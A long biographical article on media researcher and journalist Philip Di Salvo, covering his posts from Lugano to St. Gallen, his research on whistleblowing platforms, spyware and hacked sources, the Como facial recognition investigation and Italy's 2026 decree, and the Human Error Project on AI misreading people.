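# Philip Di Salvo: his career in journalism and research, from Lugano to the University of St. Gallen

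## Who is Philip Di Salvo, and what posts has he held?

Philip Di Salvo is a media researcher and freelance journalist who works on leaks, surveillance and the social effects of artificial intelligence. He is a senior researcher and lecturer at the University of St. Gallen (HSG) in Switzerland. Before that, he spent about ten years at Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), the Italian-speaking university in Lugano, where he earned a master's degree and a doctorate and then taught journalism.

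Philip Di Salvo is a journalist and researcher whose work covers AI and surveillance. He has written two books on whistleblowing, reported on facial recognition for the Italian press, and interviewed reporters and technologists about spyware, software that can expose a journalist's whole digital life to an attacker. At the University of St. Gallen, he has worked on the Human Error Project, which studies how algorithms misread people. He has combined journalism and scholarship almost from the start of his career. In 2011, a year before he finished his master's, he was already writing for the European Journalism Observatory (EJO), a network of research institutions that publishes analysis of journalism and the media industry.

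The table follows the newest official list of his degrees and posts, which was on the University of St. Gallen's website in June 2026. The exception is his starting date at St. Gallen, which the university leaves out.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | BA in Lettere | Università degli Studi di Milano |
| 2012 | MA in Media Management | USI, Lugano |
| 2012–2018 | Doctoral candidate and research assistant | USI, Institute of Media and Journalism |
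| 2018 | PhD in Communication Sciences, magna cum laude | USI |
| 2018–2021 | Postdoctoral researcher and lecturer | USI, Institute of Media and Journalism |
| 2018–2020 | Lecturer | Nuova Accademia di Belle Arti (NABA), Milan |
| 2021–2022 | Visiting fellow | London School of Economics (LSE) |
| Between 2021 and April 2024, to the present | Postdoctoral researcher, now senior researcher and lecturer | University of St. Gallen |
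| Summer 2024 | Visiting fellow | Harvard University |

### Milan and Lugano

*Lettere* is an Italian arts degree centred on literature, and English-language biographies of Di Salvo usually translate it as "literature". From Milan he moved to Lugano, Switzerland, for his master's. He wrote his thesis on WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents online, according to an early biography, the European Journalism Observatory's *Philip Di Salvo*. WikiLeaks had begun releasing large sets of secret US military and diplomatic files in 2010, and people were still arguing about those releases while he was studying it.

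Sources give two names for Di Salvo's master's degree. The EJO listed it as Communication Sciences, as did *Philip Di Salvo*, a contributor page from his doctoral years on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The University of St. Gallen lists it as Media Management, as does *Dr. Philip Di Salvo*, his colleagues' page about him at The Human Error Project. Media Management is the newer official name and the safer one to use. Both names may well be correct, if Media Management was the programme and Communication Sciences the wider field, which is also the field of his doctorate.

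He stayed in Lugano for that doctorate, at USI's Institute of Media and Journalism (IMeG, from its Italian name), while also working as a journalist. USI founded the institute in 2004 within its faculty of communication, culture and society. According to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Rapporto annuale 2024/25* (2026), the institute's research areas include digital journalism, AI, media regulation, the history of the web, fan cultures and the video essay. Its staff teach at bachelor's, master's and doctoral level and work with broadcasters, festivals and professional bodies outside the university.

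Di Salvo wrote his dissertation on newsrooms' adoption of encrypted whistleblowing platforms, websites through which sources can send documents anonymously. He received his doctorate in the summer of 2018 and stayed on at the institute as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer. He taught journalism there to bachelor's and master's students, according to his profile at the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR). He also lectured at NABA, an art and design academy in Milan.

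He maintained some of his Lugano ties by co-writing research. In 2020, he wrote an article with Colin Porlezza, who now directs the institute, on the opportunities and risks of hackers as sources for journalists. It was one of 31 items in the publication list on the University of St. Gallen's *Philip Di Salvo* page as of July 2024.

### The European Journalism Observatory

The European Journalism Observatory (EJO) said on its twentieth anniversary that Stephan Russ-Mohl had founded it in 2004 with colleagues at USI, and that they had opened the first websites in German, Italian and English. USI dates the foundation to 2005 in its annual report, but the EJO's editors were already running a tenth-anniversary series in March 2014, which fits the earlier year. The EJO began as a Lugano project and is now a decentralised network of institutes, including the Technical University of Dortmund, Charles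 University in Prague and Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, with sites in eleven languages.

The European Journalism Observatory (EJO) aims to bring research to people who work in the media. In *European Journalism Observatory (EJO)*, Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) says the network aims to narrow the gap between newsrooms and communications research, and to connect the journalism cultures of Europe and the United States. According to the EJO's *The Observatory*, the network's staff publish articles on journalism and media research, hold conferences and workshops, and compare developments across countries. Readers include journalists, media managers and students. USI and City, University of London run the English site together.

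Di Salvo began as a contributor in 2011 and later became editor of the Italian site, though the exact date is unclear. He was editor while he was a doctoral candidate, and gave that as his role in the author's note to a 2016 journal article. According to the ECPR, he was still editor when he went to London as a visiting fellow. When the Human Error Project introduced him as a member of its team at St. Gallen, it listed the editorship among his past work. He therefore seems to have given it up around the time he left Lugano, after about a decade with the network.

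His job included reporting practical news for journalists. In March 2015, for example, he wrote for the European Journalism Observatory's English site about a new online platform from Diritto di Sapere ("right to know"), an Italian non-governmental organisation. Citizens and journalists could immediately use it to send Italian authorities automated freedom of information requests, which are legal demands that a public body release documents it holds.

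On 3 April 2016, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Panama Papers, an investigation based on a huge leak of records about offshore companies. The next day, in an article on the Italian site of the European Journalism Observatory (EJO), Di Salvo predicted that the investigation would mark a turning point for journalism. In November 2017 he did more typical EJO work, summarising an academic study for people who don't read academic journals. The researchers found that the people who comment on news articles online were a minority of readers who were very active on social media, strongly partisan and particularly interested in hard news. Editors could use this finding when deciding how much weight to give comments.

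He also did interviews, including one with Ezio Mauro, then editor of the Italian daily La Repubblica, about the future of journalism for the tenth-anniversary series. A year later he wrote about Aron Pilhofer, newly appointed to run digital work at The Guardian, and the trouble that even a newspaper of that size was having in moving online. He also wrote about business models, Snapchat, BuzzFeed and information design.

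Besides this general media coverage, he kept writing about the subject of his doctorate. In January 2014 he wrote about the debate between Bill Keller, the former executive editor of The New York Times, and Glenn Greenwald, who had broken the story of Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2016 he reported from Perugia on what the Snowden disclosures had meant for journalism three years on, and in March 2019 he wrote about the place whistleblowing had gained in democratic life over the previous decade. Through the EJO he reached readers outside academia with questions he was also studying as a researcher.

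Di Salvo's author archive on the European Journalism Observatory's Italian site fills at least fourteen pages. At ten articles a page, that is well over a hundred articles, not counting those in English.

### London, St. Gallen and Harvard

In 2021 Di Salvo went to the London School of Economics, where he was a visiting fellow in the media and communications department. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public funder of research, paid for the stay with an Early Postdoc.Mobility grant, which let researchers with a recent doctorate spend time at an institution abroad.

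The ECPR's profile from this period describes him as still based at USI and lecturing at NABA during the fellowship, but the University of St. Gallen lists his USI post as ending in 2021 and his NABA post in 2020. The most likely explanation is that the profile was written early in the fellowship and only partly updated, so the university's dates are more reliable.

Neither the university nor any other organisation that has published his biography says when he joined St. Gallen. His LSE fellowship ended in 2022, and by April 2024 The Conversation was introducing him as a postdoctoral researcher at St. Gallen. No biography mentions another job in between, so the most natural guess is that he started in 2022, soon after leaving London.

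Di Salvo probably became a senior researcher at the University of St. Gallen between the summer of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. After his Harvard fellowship in the summer of 2024, the University of Zurich's page *Dr. Philip Di Salvo* still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher, while an older version of St. Gallen's profile, *Philip Di Salvo*, listed him as "researcher and lecturer". By the autumn of 2025, St. Gallen was advertising a workshop with him as "senior researcher and lecturer". Websites lag behind appointments, so he could have taken the post somewhat earlier.

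About the Harvard fellowship itself there is little to add. His biographers give the season and the university, without a department or a project.

### The present post

Di Salvo belongs to two units at St. Gallen, which is why some biographies place him in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences and others in the Institute for Media and Communications Management. The university lists both in his address. Within them he works for the Chair of Media and Culture. In the Swiss and German system, a chair is a professor and the staff who research and teach under them. This chair is small, with four names on its team list when the university updated it in the University of St. Gallen's *Forschungsexpertise & -projekte*. In late August 2026 Di Salvo was still there as senior researcher and lecturer, and there is no sign that he has moved since.

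The professor is Veronica Barassi, an anthropologist known for her work on children's data. She and her team explain in the University of St. Gallen's *Media & Culture* that they study the social effects of AI and the relation between media and social change. They mostly use qualitative methods: long interviews, focus groups and ethnography, in which a researcher observes people in their own setting. Di Salvo's research fits closely with theirs. In Safety of Journalists' *Philip Di Salvo*, a profile from his postdoctoral period, he named interviews and qualitative content analysis as his methods and described a project on how journalists make sense of AI errors.

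He teaches a bachelor's course called "How Datafication, Surveillance and AI are Changing Media", part of the university's Contextual Studies, which students take alongside their main subject. On 21 April 2026 he opened one session to the public, according to *How Datafication, Surveillance and AI are Changing Media* (2026), an event listing in the St. Gallen culture magazine Saiten. The session was about news in an age of synthetic media and distrust, and his guest was Roger de Weck, a former director general of the Swiss public broadcaster SRG and former editor-in-chief of the German weekly Die Zeit.

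The announcement for the session, in SQUARE's *Personality in Residence*, gives an idea of the course's argument. Each wave of digital technology has benefited journalism but also made it less central to society. Generative AI speeds this up more than any earlier technology, and it is the first journalists have faced that can imitate human language at scale. The question for the class was how newsrooms could respond while keeping their audience's trust.

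He also teaches working journalists. The chair offers short professional workshops, each of which takes up to 20 people and costs 550 Swiss francs, and Di Salvo is the contact for both of the recent ones. The first, the University of St. Gallen's *Professional Journalism Workshop* on leading journalism in the age of AI, took place on two Saturdays in November (2025, judging by the calendar). Di Salvo led the opening three-hour session, in which participants compared their expectations and worries about AI in the newsroom. The other teachers were Alessandro Alviani, who leads work on generative AI at Süddeutsche Zeitung's digital arm, and Charlie Beckett, who runs a journalism think-tank in the LSE department where Di Salvo had been a fellow.

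For 2026 the chair chose a narrower and more practical subject, detecting AI-generated images and video. Participants in this second *Professional Journalism Workshop* at the University of St. Gallen first meet online to map where false material enters the news and where somebody has to decide whether to trust it. They then spend a full day in St. Gallen. There, Di Salvo teaches the theory of how synthetic material gets into the news cycle, why it spreads and what harm it does. Christo Buschek, a programmer and Pulitzer Prize-winning investigative journalist who works at Der Spiegel, then has the participants check images and videos themselves under simulated deadline pressure.

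## What did his research on whistleblowing platforms examine, and where did it lead?

Di Salvo's doctoral research examined how newsrooms can receive secret documents without exposing the people who send them. A source who emails a journalist leaves records that an employer or a government may later find. To avoid this, WikiLeaks had offered an encrypted system for anonymous submissions since 2006. Chelsea Manning, then a US soldier, used encrypted channels to send it US military and diplomatic files.

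Edward Snowden's leaks made the problem much harder to ignore in 2013 by revealing how extensively the NSA could monitor people online. Few reporters were ready for that. In *Hacking/Journalism* (2017), an essay from his doctoral years, Di Salvo wrote that Glenn Greenwald allegedly came close to losing the story because he didn't follow Snowden's request to use safer channels. Media scholars went on to write a great deal about WikiLeaks and Snowden but much less about the tools, a gap Di Salvo pointed out in *Digital Whistleblowing Platforms in Journalism* (2020).

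### How an encrypted platform works

Most whistleblowing platforms run on one of two free, open-source programs. The Freedom of the Press Foundation in San Francisco develops SecureDrop, and Italy's Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights develops GlobaLeaks. More than 80 projects had copied WikiLeaks' approach by 2020, mainly with these two programs, according to Porlezza and Di Salvo (2020), in *The Accountability and Transparency of Whistleblowing Platforms*. The programs differ in technical details but follow a similar idea. With SecureDrop, a leak goes like this:

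1. The source installs the Tor Browser, which sends traffic through a chain of relays so that no single relay knows both who is connecting and which site they want.
2. The source opens the newsroom's submission page, which is on the Tor network, and uploads files or writes a message. The page doesn't ask for a name, email address or phone number.
3. SecureDrop gives the source a random codename, which the source can use later to come back and read any reply.
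4. The software encrypts the submission and stores it on a server that the news organisation controls and keeps apart from its other systems.
5. A journalist logs in to look for new material, because for security reasons the system sends no notifications. In the standard set-up, the journalist then moves the encrypted file to a computer that stays offline, and decrypts and reads it there.

*Securing Whistleblowing in the Digital Age* (2021) is Di Salvo's study of SecureDrop in newsrooms. A journalist at The Guardian told him that SecureDrop's main advantage over an encrypted messaging app such as Signal is that the source and the journalist don't need to know each other first. Another interviewee, at the Canadian broadcaster CBC, said that a newsroom can't be forced to name a source in a lawsuit if it doesn't know who sent the document.

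None of this makes a leak safe. Encryption can't help a source whose computer already has spyware on it, or whose employer can work out from the documents who had access to them. SecureDrop's developers warn that anyone promising 100% security is not telling the truth. Sources also have to manage Tor without help, which may put off people with little technical skill. Di Salvo argues that sources need legal protection and careful journalists as well as encryption.

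### The dissertation and the two books

Di Salvo studied how these platforms had spread, how they operated, and how the people behind them saw their work, which was somewhere between journalism, hacking and activism. The English book that followed the dissertation, published by Palgrave Macmillan in 2020, is a qualitative study of 21 platforms in 15 countries. He summarised it for reporters in *The Rise of Digital Whistleblowing Platforms*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In the article, he sorts the platforms into at least four groups by what happens to a leak after it arrives.

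| Type | What happens to the leak | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A small organisation, collective or activist group reports on it or puts the documents online | MagyarLeaks, Hungary |
| Collaborative | The platform's team publishes stories with selected media partners | IrpiLeaks, Italy |
| Multi-stakeholder | The source chooses which news organisations receive it | PubLeaks, Netherlands |
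| Media | An established news organisation uses it for its own reporting | Die Zeit's Briefkasten, Germany |

All four types can use the same software. What differs is who sees the documents first and who decides what to publish.

Di Salvo also found that the newer platforms admired WikiLeaks and took up the idea of an encrypted dropbox. But they rejected the policy of publishing everything and looked for more balanced ways to handle what they received. WikiLeaks gave them more reason for caution in 2016, when it released emails that it attributed to Turkey's governing party. The scholar Zeynep Tufekci objected that the material contained information about private citizens.

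That episode was part of the background to his study with Colin Porlezza of whether the platforms were as open about themselves as they wanted others to be. They compared the four examples in the table, reading what each platform published about its work and interviewing one editor from each. Transparency was uneven, and the platforms mostly left dealing with the public to their media partners. The question was fair, since these organisations exist to expose others, but four interviews are too few to say much about the other 80 or so projects.

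Whistleblowing platforms have also spread outside journalism. Di Salvo later wrote a chapter for the collection *Digital Media and Grassroots Anti-Corruption* on the platform at Transparency International Italia, an anti-corruption group.

A year before the English book, Di Salvo published one in Italian, *Leaks. Whistleblowing e hacking nell'età senza segreti* ("Whistleblowing and hacking in the age without secrets"), with LUISS University Press in Rome. Judging by its title, it covers a broader subject, leaks and hacking in general. The English book is for specialists, with 188 pages on one kind of tool and a list price of almost €59.

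The English book was well received. Einar Thorsen, a professor of journalism at Bournemouth University, calls it the first exploratory study of whistleblowing platforms, though this is an endorsement on the publisher's page and carries less weight than a review. Saskia Sell (2020) reviewed the book for the German journal Publizistik.

### Journalists and hackers

Di Salvo uses two borrowed concepts to explain how hackers' tools got into newsrooms. The first is the "trading zone", historian of science Peter Galison's term for a shared space where people from different backgrounds work together for a common purpose. When WikiLeaks partnered with newspapers in 2010, it brought the documents and the technology, and the newspapers brought editors and an audience. Hackers had always valued encryption as a form of political resistance to surveillance, while journalists valued it mostly as a way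 to protect sources.

The other concept, sociologist Thomas Gieryn's "boundary work", describes how members of a profession argue over who and what belongs in it. In Di Salvo's account, journalists accepted encryption fairly easily because it helped them do something they already considered their duty.

News organizations were less sure about the hackers themselves. His 2017 essay contrasts The Intercept, which covered hacking sympathetically, with The New York Times, which was notably critical of Julian Assange. The Washington Post urged President Obama not to pardon Snowden, even though it had won a Pulitzer Prize for its NSA coverage and had its own SecureDrop.

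### What arrived through SecureDrop

In his 2021 article, Di Salvo looked at what newsrooms said about SecureDrop and what they gained from it. He analysed web pages from 22 English-language news organisations in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Then, in the first half of 2020, he interviewed six journalists for about half an hour each.

Of the 22 outlets, 17 mentioned on their pages that the software disguises a source's traffic, and 13 warned that no system is completely secure. Nine described how they physically controlled their servers. Di Salvo concludes that all the outlets showed both confidence and concern about security. This slightly overstates his findings, since his table lists a statement about risk for only 17 of them.

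According to the interviews, most of what arrived was useless. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, got one or two submissions a day at most, and perhaps one useful one a year. Its journalist remembered a press release for an unknown rapper's mixtape and messages from people who believed that spies had put implants in their brains. The USA Today interviewee didn't know of any story that came from a SecureDrop tip. HuffPost adopted the software around 2016, expecting leaks from inside the Trump administration, but found that most people were happy to use ordinary email.

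The Guardian did better, receiving useful information every week. Di Salvo suggests that a newsroom's reputation for handling leaks and how visibly it advertises the platform both affect how many leaks it gets.

The Motherboard journalist explained why SecureDrop is worth keeping with a comparison borrowed from Kevin Poulsen, the Wired editor who first thought of the tool. A restaurant has a wheelchair ramp because somebody may need it one day, even if nobody does today. This account of the tool's value seems right to me, and it also explains why counting stories is a poor way to measure that value.

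### Surveillance and spyware

A secure dropbox protects only the moment of contact, and Di Salvo went on to study the rest of a reporter's digital life. For *We have to act like our devices are already infected* (2022), he interviewed investigative journalists in Italy, Germany, Hungary, Spain, Switzerland and the UK, all affiliated with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. They worried most about surveillance they couldn't see, and also feared phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. Some had become fatalistic and assumed that somebody might be watching whatever they did.

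In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an international reporting consortium, revealed that clients of the Israeli company NSO had selected at least 180 journalists as potential targets for its Pegasus spyware. Pegasus could infect a phone through a "zero-click" attack, which exploits a software flaw and doesn't require the owner to open anything.

Di Salvo (2024), in *Dealing with the Black Box*, reports on 14 interviews about this threat. He held them in autumn 2022 with journalists, technologists and policy specialists, most of them at European newsrooms and digital rights groups. They usually brought up the safety of their sources before their own. They also described the strain of never knowing whether a phone was infected, which only a forensic examination can determine.

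Encryption, which addressed many of the problems in his earlier work, is little use against spyware. Signal protects a message as it travels between two phones, but spyware on either phone can read it. The interviewees recommended keeping software up to date, using separate devices for sensitive work, and thinking through who might want to attack and why. These steps limit the damage and make an attack more expensive, but they can't stop the most advanced spyware.

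The interviewees disagreed about who needed to worry. Some thought the danger was mostly to reporters covering national security or working under authoritarian governments. Di Salvo had said something similar in EDJNet's *A conversation on surveillance in journalism*, an interview from his London fellowship. He described Pegasus as the scariest scenario but a narrow one, while mass surveillance was urgent for everyone in journalism. One of his later interviewees rejected the idea that only a "million dollar journalist" was at risk. This person argued that a buyer pays for a capability and can then reuse it on much less prominent people for trivial reasons.

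Di Salvo does not resolve the disagreement, which he attributes to the secrecy of the spyware market. He also warns that the average European journalist probably knows less about the threat than his interviewees, who were experts.

### When the source is a hacker

His most recent work on leaks is about sources who obtain material by hacking. He and Porlezza use a definition of a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblowers have usually seen the wrongdoing from inside and can explain what the documents mean. A hacker may have no connection to the organisation and may not understand the files. The hacker may also be an activist, a criminal or a government agent, and the journalist can't easily tell which.

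The theft of emails from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 is the best-known example. State-controlled hackers took the emails and released them through several channels, including WikiLeaks, during a presidential election. The emails were newsworthy, but journalists who reported on them risked helping a hack-and-leak operation succeed.

Di Salvo and Porlezza had already examined a more sympathetic case in *Hybrid professionalism in journalism* (2020). In 2017 two hackers, acting independently, gave Motherboard data from Retina-X and FlexiSpy, which sold "stalkerware", software that people use to spy on partners or employees. The hackers said they wanted to send the industry a message. Joseph Cox, one of the two reporters on the story, later wrote that journalists can avoid becoming a hacker's "puppet" by finding out why the source is leaking and telling readers where the material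 came from.

Di Salvo and Porlezza agree with him but add that a hacker's real intentions can remain doubtful even after a conversation about them. They also think hackers may sometimes be the only available sources on secretive businesses like this one, so refusing all hacked material would mean losing those sources. They studied a single investigation by two specialists and called for research in more newsrooms.

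In *Hacked, Leaked, Reported*, Di Salvo (2026) takes up that question by interviewing expert journalists in the US, the UK and the rest of Europe who routinely use hacked data to cover technology, cybersecurity, conflict and politics. The article examines how they deal with hackers, check where a leak came from and whether it is credible, and tell readers about its origins. He argues that these cases are more complex than traditional work with whistleblowers and increasingly come up outside technology reporting.

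Some of the stalkerware data had reached Motherboard through SecureDrop. Journalists in the earlier research saw not knowing who a source was as an advantage, but that anonymity also makes it harder to judge a hacker's motives. Reporters can still test the files, but raw hacked data may include private information, disinformation or clues to the leaker's identity. Speakers on a panel that GIJN covered recommended getting such data from archives that filter it first, like DDoSecrets, a journalism collective launched in 2018.

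## What has he done as a journalist?

Di Salvo has worked as a freelance journalist alongside his university posts, mostly on technology and mostly for Italian outlets. He has written for Wired Italia, Esquire, the daily newspaper Domani and the Italian edition of Vice's Motherboard. He has also contributed to RSI, Switzerland's Italian-language public broadcaster, and made a technology programme for the Milan station Radio Raheem. He has served on the board of the DIG Festival, an Italian festival of investigative journalism.

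On 9 June 2020 Wired Italia published an investigation by Di Salvo, Laura Carrer and Riccardo Coluccini into facial recognition cameras in Como, a city in northern Italy. They had no leaked material and used only methods open to anyone, mainly freedom of information requests. The story reached both city hall and the national parliament.

### The cameras in Como

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces. The reporters wanted to know how a quiet, medium-sized city came to buy it. They obtained some of the documents through FOIA4journalists, a Transparency International Italia project that Carrer headed, and put them online. Later in 2020 they retold the story in English in *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*, a case study for Privacy International, a London-based campaign group.

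In September 2018 the Chinese technology company Huawei approached the city of Como to show its "smart city" products and pointed to its other installations in Italy. Como then put a facial recognition system out to tender. The only bidder, A2A Smart City, which is part of the energy group A2A, won the contract and installed Huawei's technology. The city's project closely resembled the one Huawei had presented and was described in the company's language about innovation. The single bid and the borrowed wording together suggest that Huawei had a large part in deciding what the city needed, though a tender with one bidder isn't improper in itself.

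The system had six cameras, which covered a park near the railway station. They could do much more than record:

- capture the faces of passers-by and search for anyone on a "blacklist";
- leave out people on a "red list" of VIPs, whose images the system wouldn't record;
- detect loitering;
- send an alert about an unattended package;
- detect someone crossing into a forbidden area.

The city's data protection impact assessment, which is supposed to identify a system's risks before it is used, included none of the more intrusive functions. Como produced the assessment after awarding the contract, too late to affect the choice of system. The assessment also didn't consider the algorithm's accuracy, although facial recognition has often been worse at identifying women and people of colour. A technical report by A2A Smart City described Asian people as "yellow", and the reporters found no sign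 that the city had objected.

In 2016 hundreds of migrants had been stuck in the park after failing to cross the Swiss border, about four kilometres away. The crisis lasted three months, but the head of the municipal police still cited it in a document about the project, writing that it had spread "a sense of insecurity among citizens". The province's chief of police, however, told the reporters that Como was one of the safest provinces in Italy and that the area around the station had only the minor problems common to such places.

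In November 2019, the city opened a second tender, worth €261,777 a year, to improve its video surveillance. The plans included "intelligent" cameras in other areas and facial recognition for some existing ones. A2A Smart City won again in January 2020.

On 26 February 2020, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Como to suspend facial recognition. The city installed the new cameras anyway in May, but kept them switched off and said they were for future use. The Wired Italia story came out in June.

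In August, local newspapers reported that the cameras had failed a test and couldn't recognise faces, contrary to their specifications. The city blamed a software update that wasn't in the original plan. Nobody has established when the test took place, but any test on passers-by after February would have violated the Garante's order.

### How far the reporting was responsible

Di Salvo himself makes the largest claim for the investigation. In *I rischi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a policy paper on European AI law, he writes that it revealed that the cameras had no legal basis and led to the Garante's order, a parliamentary question and a national moratorium. He also writes that the system was bought in the summer of 2020, which can't be right, since the Garante had already suspended it by then. Each of the three claimed consequences needs to be assessed separately.

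The reporters' requests for information may well have prompted the Garante's order, though the published article can't have. In January 2019 A2A Smart City had told the city that it was contacting the Garante. The reporters concluded from the text of the decision that the company never did, and that the Garante opened its inquiry after they had asked it for information. Their inference is plausible and fits the dates.

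Independent accounts neither confirm nor contradict it. *Facial Recognition*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, and *Videosorveglianza biometrica degli enti pubblici*, by the legal technology specialists Gilardi and Vaciago, both explain the decision without mentioning the reporters. Lawyers writing about a ruling have little reason to discuss who tipped off the regulator, so I wouldn't read much into the omission.

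These accounts do explain why Como lost. The city had relied on a 2009 law that lets municipalities use video surveillance in public places, and on a 2018 decree about data processing by the police. The Garante agreed that the decree applied. But the decree allows the authorities to process biometric data, such as measurements that identify a face, only when this is strictly necessary, with proper safeguards, and when a law specifically provides for it. No such law existed, so Como could keep its cameras only for ordinary video surveillance.

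The Garante had been more lenient with the national police. In July 2018 it had accepted SARI Enterprise, which compares a photograph with the police's archive of mugshots, because it saw the software as a faster version of a search that officers already did by hand. Como's cameras would have examined the faces of everyone who walked through a park. The legal weakness therefore didn't depend on the reporting, and the reporters probably contributed by getting the Garante to look into Como's system.

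The parliamentary question is easier to credit to them. Wired Italia was already reporting on it on 10 June 2020, the day after the investigation appeared, so a connection is hard to doubt.

The moratorium is a weaker case. Filippo Sensi, a member of parliament, proposed it on 14 April 2021, ten months after the article. His bill would have suspended the use of facial recognition in public spaces by companies and public bodies until the end of that year. Two days later the Garante rejected SARI Real Time, a police system for comparing faces in live video with a watch-list. It objected that the police would have to process the biometric data of everyone in view, including people at political events, to find the few they were looking for.

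In *Italy wins*, Carrer and Coluccini reported both events for Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. They didn't mention Como, even though they had co-written the investigation and had reason to claim some credit. They noted that the Garante had opened its SARI Real Time inquiry in November 2017 after a news article. Journalism therefore seems to have helped bring facial recognition before the regulator and parliament, but the police system and the campaign also played a part, so "contributed to" would be a fairer description of the Como story's influence than Di Salvo's "led to".

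The reporters also had ties to that campaign. Coluccini was vice-president of the Hermes Center, the digital rights group that develops GlobaLeaks and led the Italian part of Reclaim Your Face. Carrer was a fellow there, and Di Salvo later wrote his policy paper for Hermes and another advocacy group. These ties are a reason to be careful with their claims about impact, but they matter less for their findings about the cameras, which readers can check against the documents.

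### What the moratorium did

Parliament did adopt a moratorium. In November 2022 it was due to last until the end of 2023 unless a specific law came first, with a large exception for judicial investigations and the fight against crime, according to Reuters' *Italy outlaws facial recognition tech, except to fight crime* (2022). The Garante had just rebuked two municipalities for experimenting with facial recognition and "smart glasses", so local authorities like Como were clearly affected.

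In 2023 parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. That same year, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi called for facial recognition in stations, hospitals and shopping areas in Rome, Milan and Naples.

Rome's Olympic Stadium best shows how much could go on in the meantime. IrpiMedia, the investigative outlet behind the IrpiLeaks platform that Di Salvo had studied, first reported on the stadium's facial recognition system in 2023. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) uses inspection records to describe how the system worked between 2021 and 2025. When it was on, cameras took seven photographs of each person who came in. The system kept them for seven days with the person's name, date of birth and seat number. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of a suspect and compare it with the images of all the spectators.

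The Garante didn't inspect this system until August 2024, three years after it was installed. In March 2025 Piantedosi assured the Senate that it complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the Garante told his ministry that the system had no adequate legal basis, and the ministry suspended it the next day. The authority had made essentially the same objection in Como five years earlier. This means that even without the moratorium, the government needed a law authorising facial recognition.

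### The 2026 decree

The government wrote that law as part of a decree adapting Italian rules to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence. The first draft would have let the police automatically turn everybody's face into biometric data at places and events that the authorities considered sensitive, including matches, concerts and demonstrations, and keep the data for seven days. On 14 July 2026 the Garante objected that this did not comply with the AI Act. The European Commission also raised concerns, and opposition parties spoke of "Big Brother" surveillance.

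Filiberto Brozzetti, who teaches AI and data law at Luiss university in Rome, defended the plan in Il Foglio's *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (2026). He argued that a photograph isn't biometric data until software converts it into measurements, such as the distance between the pupils. He said the police wouldn't be profiling the public in advance if they did this only after a crime, to identify suspects, and with a prosecutor's authorisation. He considered seven days a reasonable time to keep the images. This is a good argument for a system with those limits, but the draft went beyond them, as Il Foglio pointed out in the same article. Brozzetti approved of the plan only if the government adopted the Garante's recommendations.

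The dispute also set two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, against each other for a week. On 4 August the cabinet approved a revised text. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) attributes the revision to the EU's warning. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) gives the government's case for the text. Prosecutors and judges would both help authorise facial recognition, and the police could store images from sensitive events but not process them biometrically in advance. After a crime, they could use the software to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, but not to search huge archives for a suspect. Deputy Justice Minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said that "the machine decides nothing" and that AI would only assist investigations.

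Critics replied that the cameras would still photograph everyone first. Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer specialising in digital rights, told IrpiMedia that identifying the people at a union meeting, a religious gathering or an LGBTQIA+ event could reveal information the law protects, and that the possibility of being identified could be enough to keep people away. The Digital Human Rights Network, a coalition that includes Amnesty International Italy and the Hermes Center, said that stadiums had for years been testing grounds for surveillance that would now move into public squares.

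The government's change was a real improvement because it stopped the automatic conversion of everyone's face into biometric data. But a single processing step can still convert a stored photograph, so the public has to trust that nobody does this without permission. The stadium's history gives some reason for doubt, because a minister vouched for its system barely two months before his ministry had to switch it off.

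The decree became law as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, and its rules took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Police forces can now identify people in real time in specified cases if a judicial authority authorises it. They can't build biometric databases by indiscriminately collecting material from the web. The decree also makes it a crime to fail to take required safety or human oversight measures for high-risk AI systems when the failure endangers life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison.

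Italy therefore now has the kind of law whose absence decided the Como case, but it doesn't obviously legalise the cameras Como bought. The government says real-time identification is for exceptional cases and limited periods, whereas Como's cameras could routinely check passers-by against a blacklist.

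## What does he research at St. Gallen, and what does he say about the risks of AI?

Di Salvo's main work on AI at St. Gallen has been for the Human Error Project, which Veronica Barassi and her team launched in 2020. He joined in 2022, according to The Human Error Project's *"Machines That Fail Us", Episode 2*. The project's central idea was already in place by then.

That idea concerns algorithmic profiling, the use of software to classify people or predict their behaviour from data. Employers, banks, police forces and immigration offices use profiling partly to avoid human error. The Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions* argues that the software makes errors too. It can be biased, because the people who build it pass on their own culture's assumptions, and inaccurate, because it works from messy, out-of-context traces of everyday life. It can also be unaccountable, because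 nobody can explain or check a prediction well enough to challenge it. The project's team call this "the human error of AI" and believe that AI systems are "often (if not always) somehow fallacious in reading humans".

A simple example is the online exam that Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, had to take during the pandemic. Software used her webcam to check for cheating, but it couldn't detect her face, so she had to shine a lamp on herself throughout the exam.

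Barassi argues that to train a system, people have to sort the world into categories, and that these categories, even the concept of a person, differ between cultures. Systems built on Western categories will therefore tend to misdescribe people who don't fit them.

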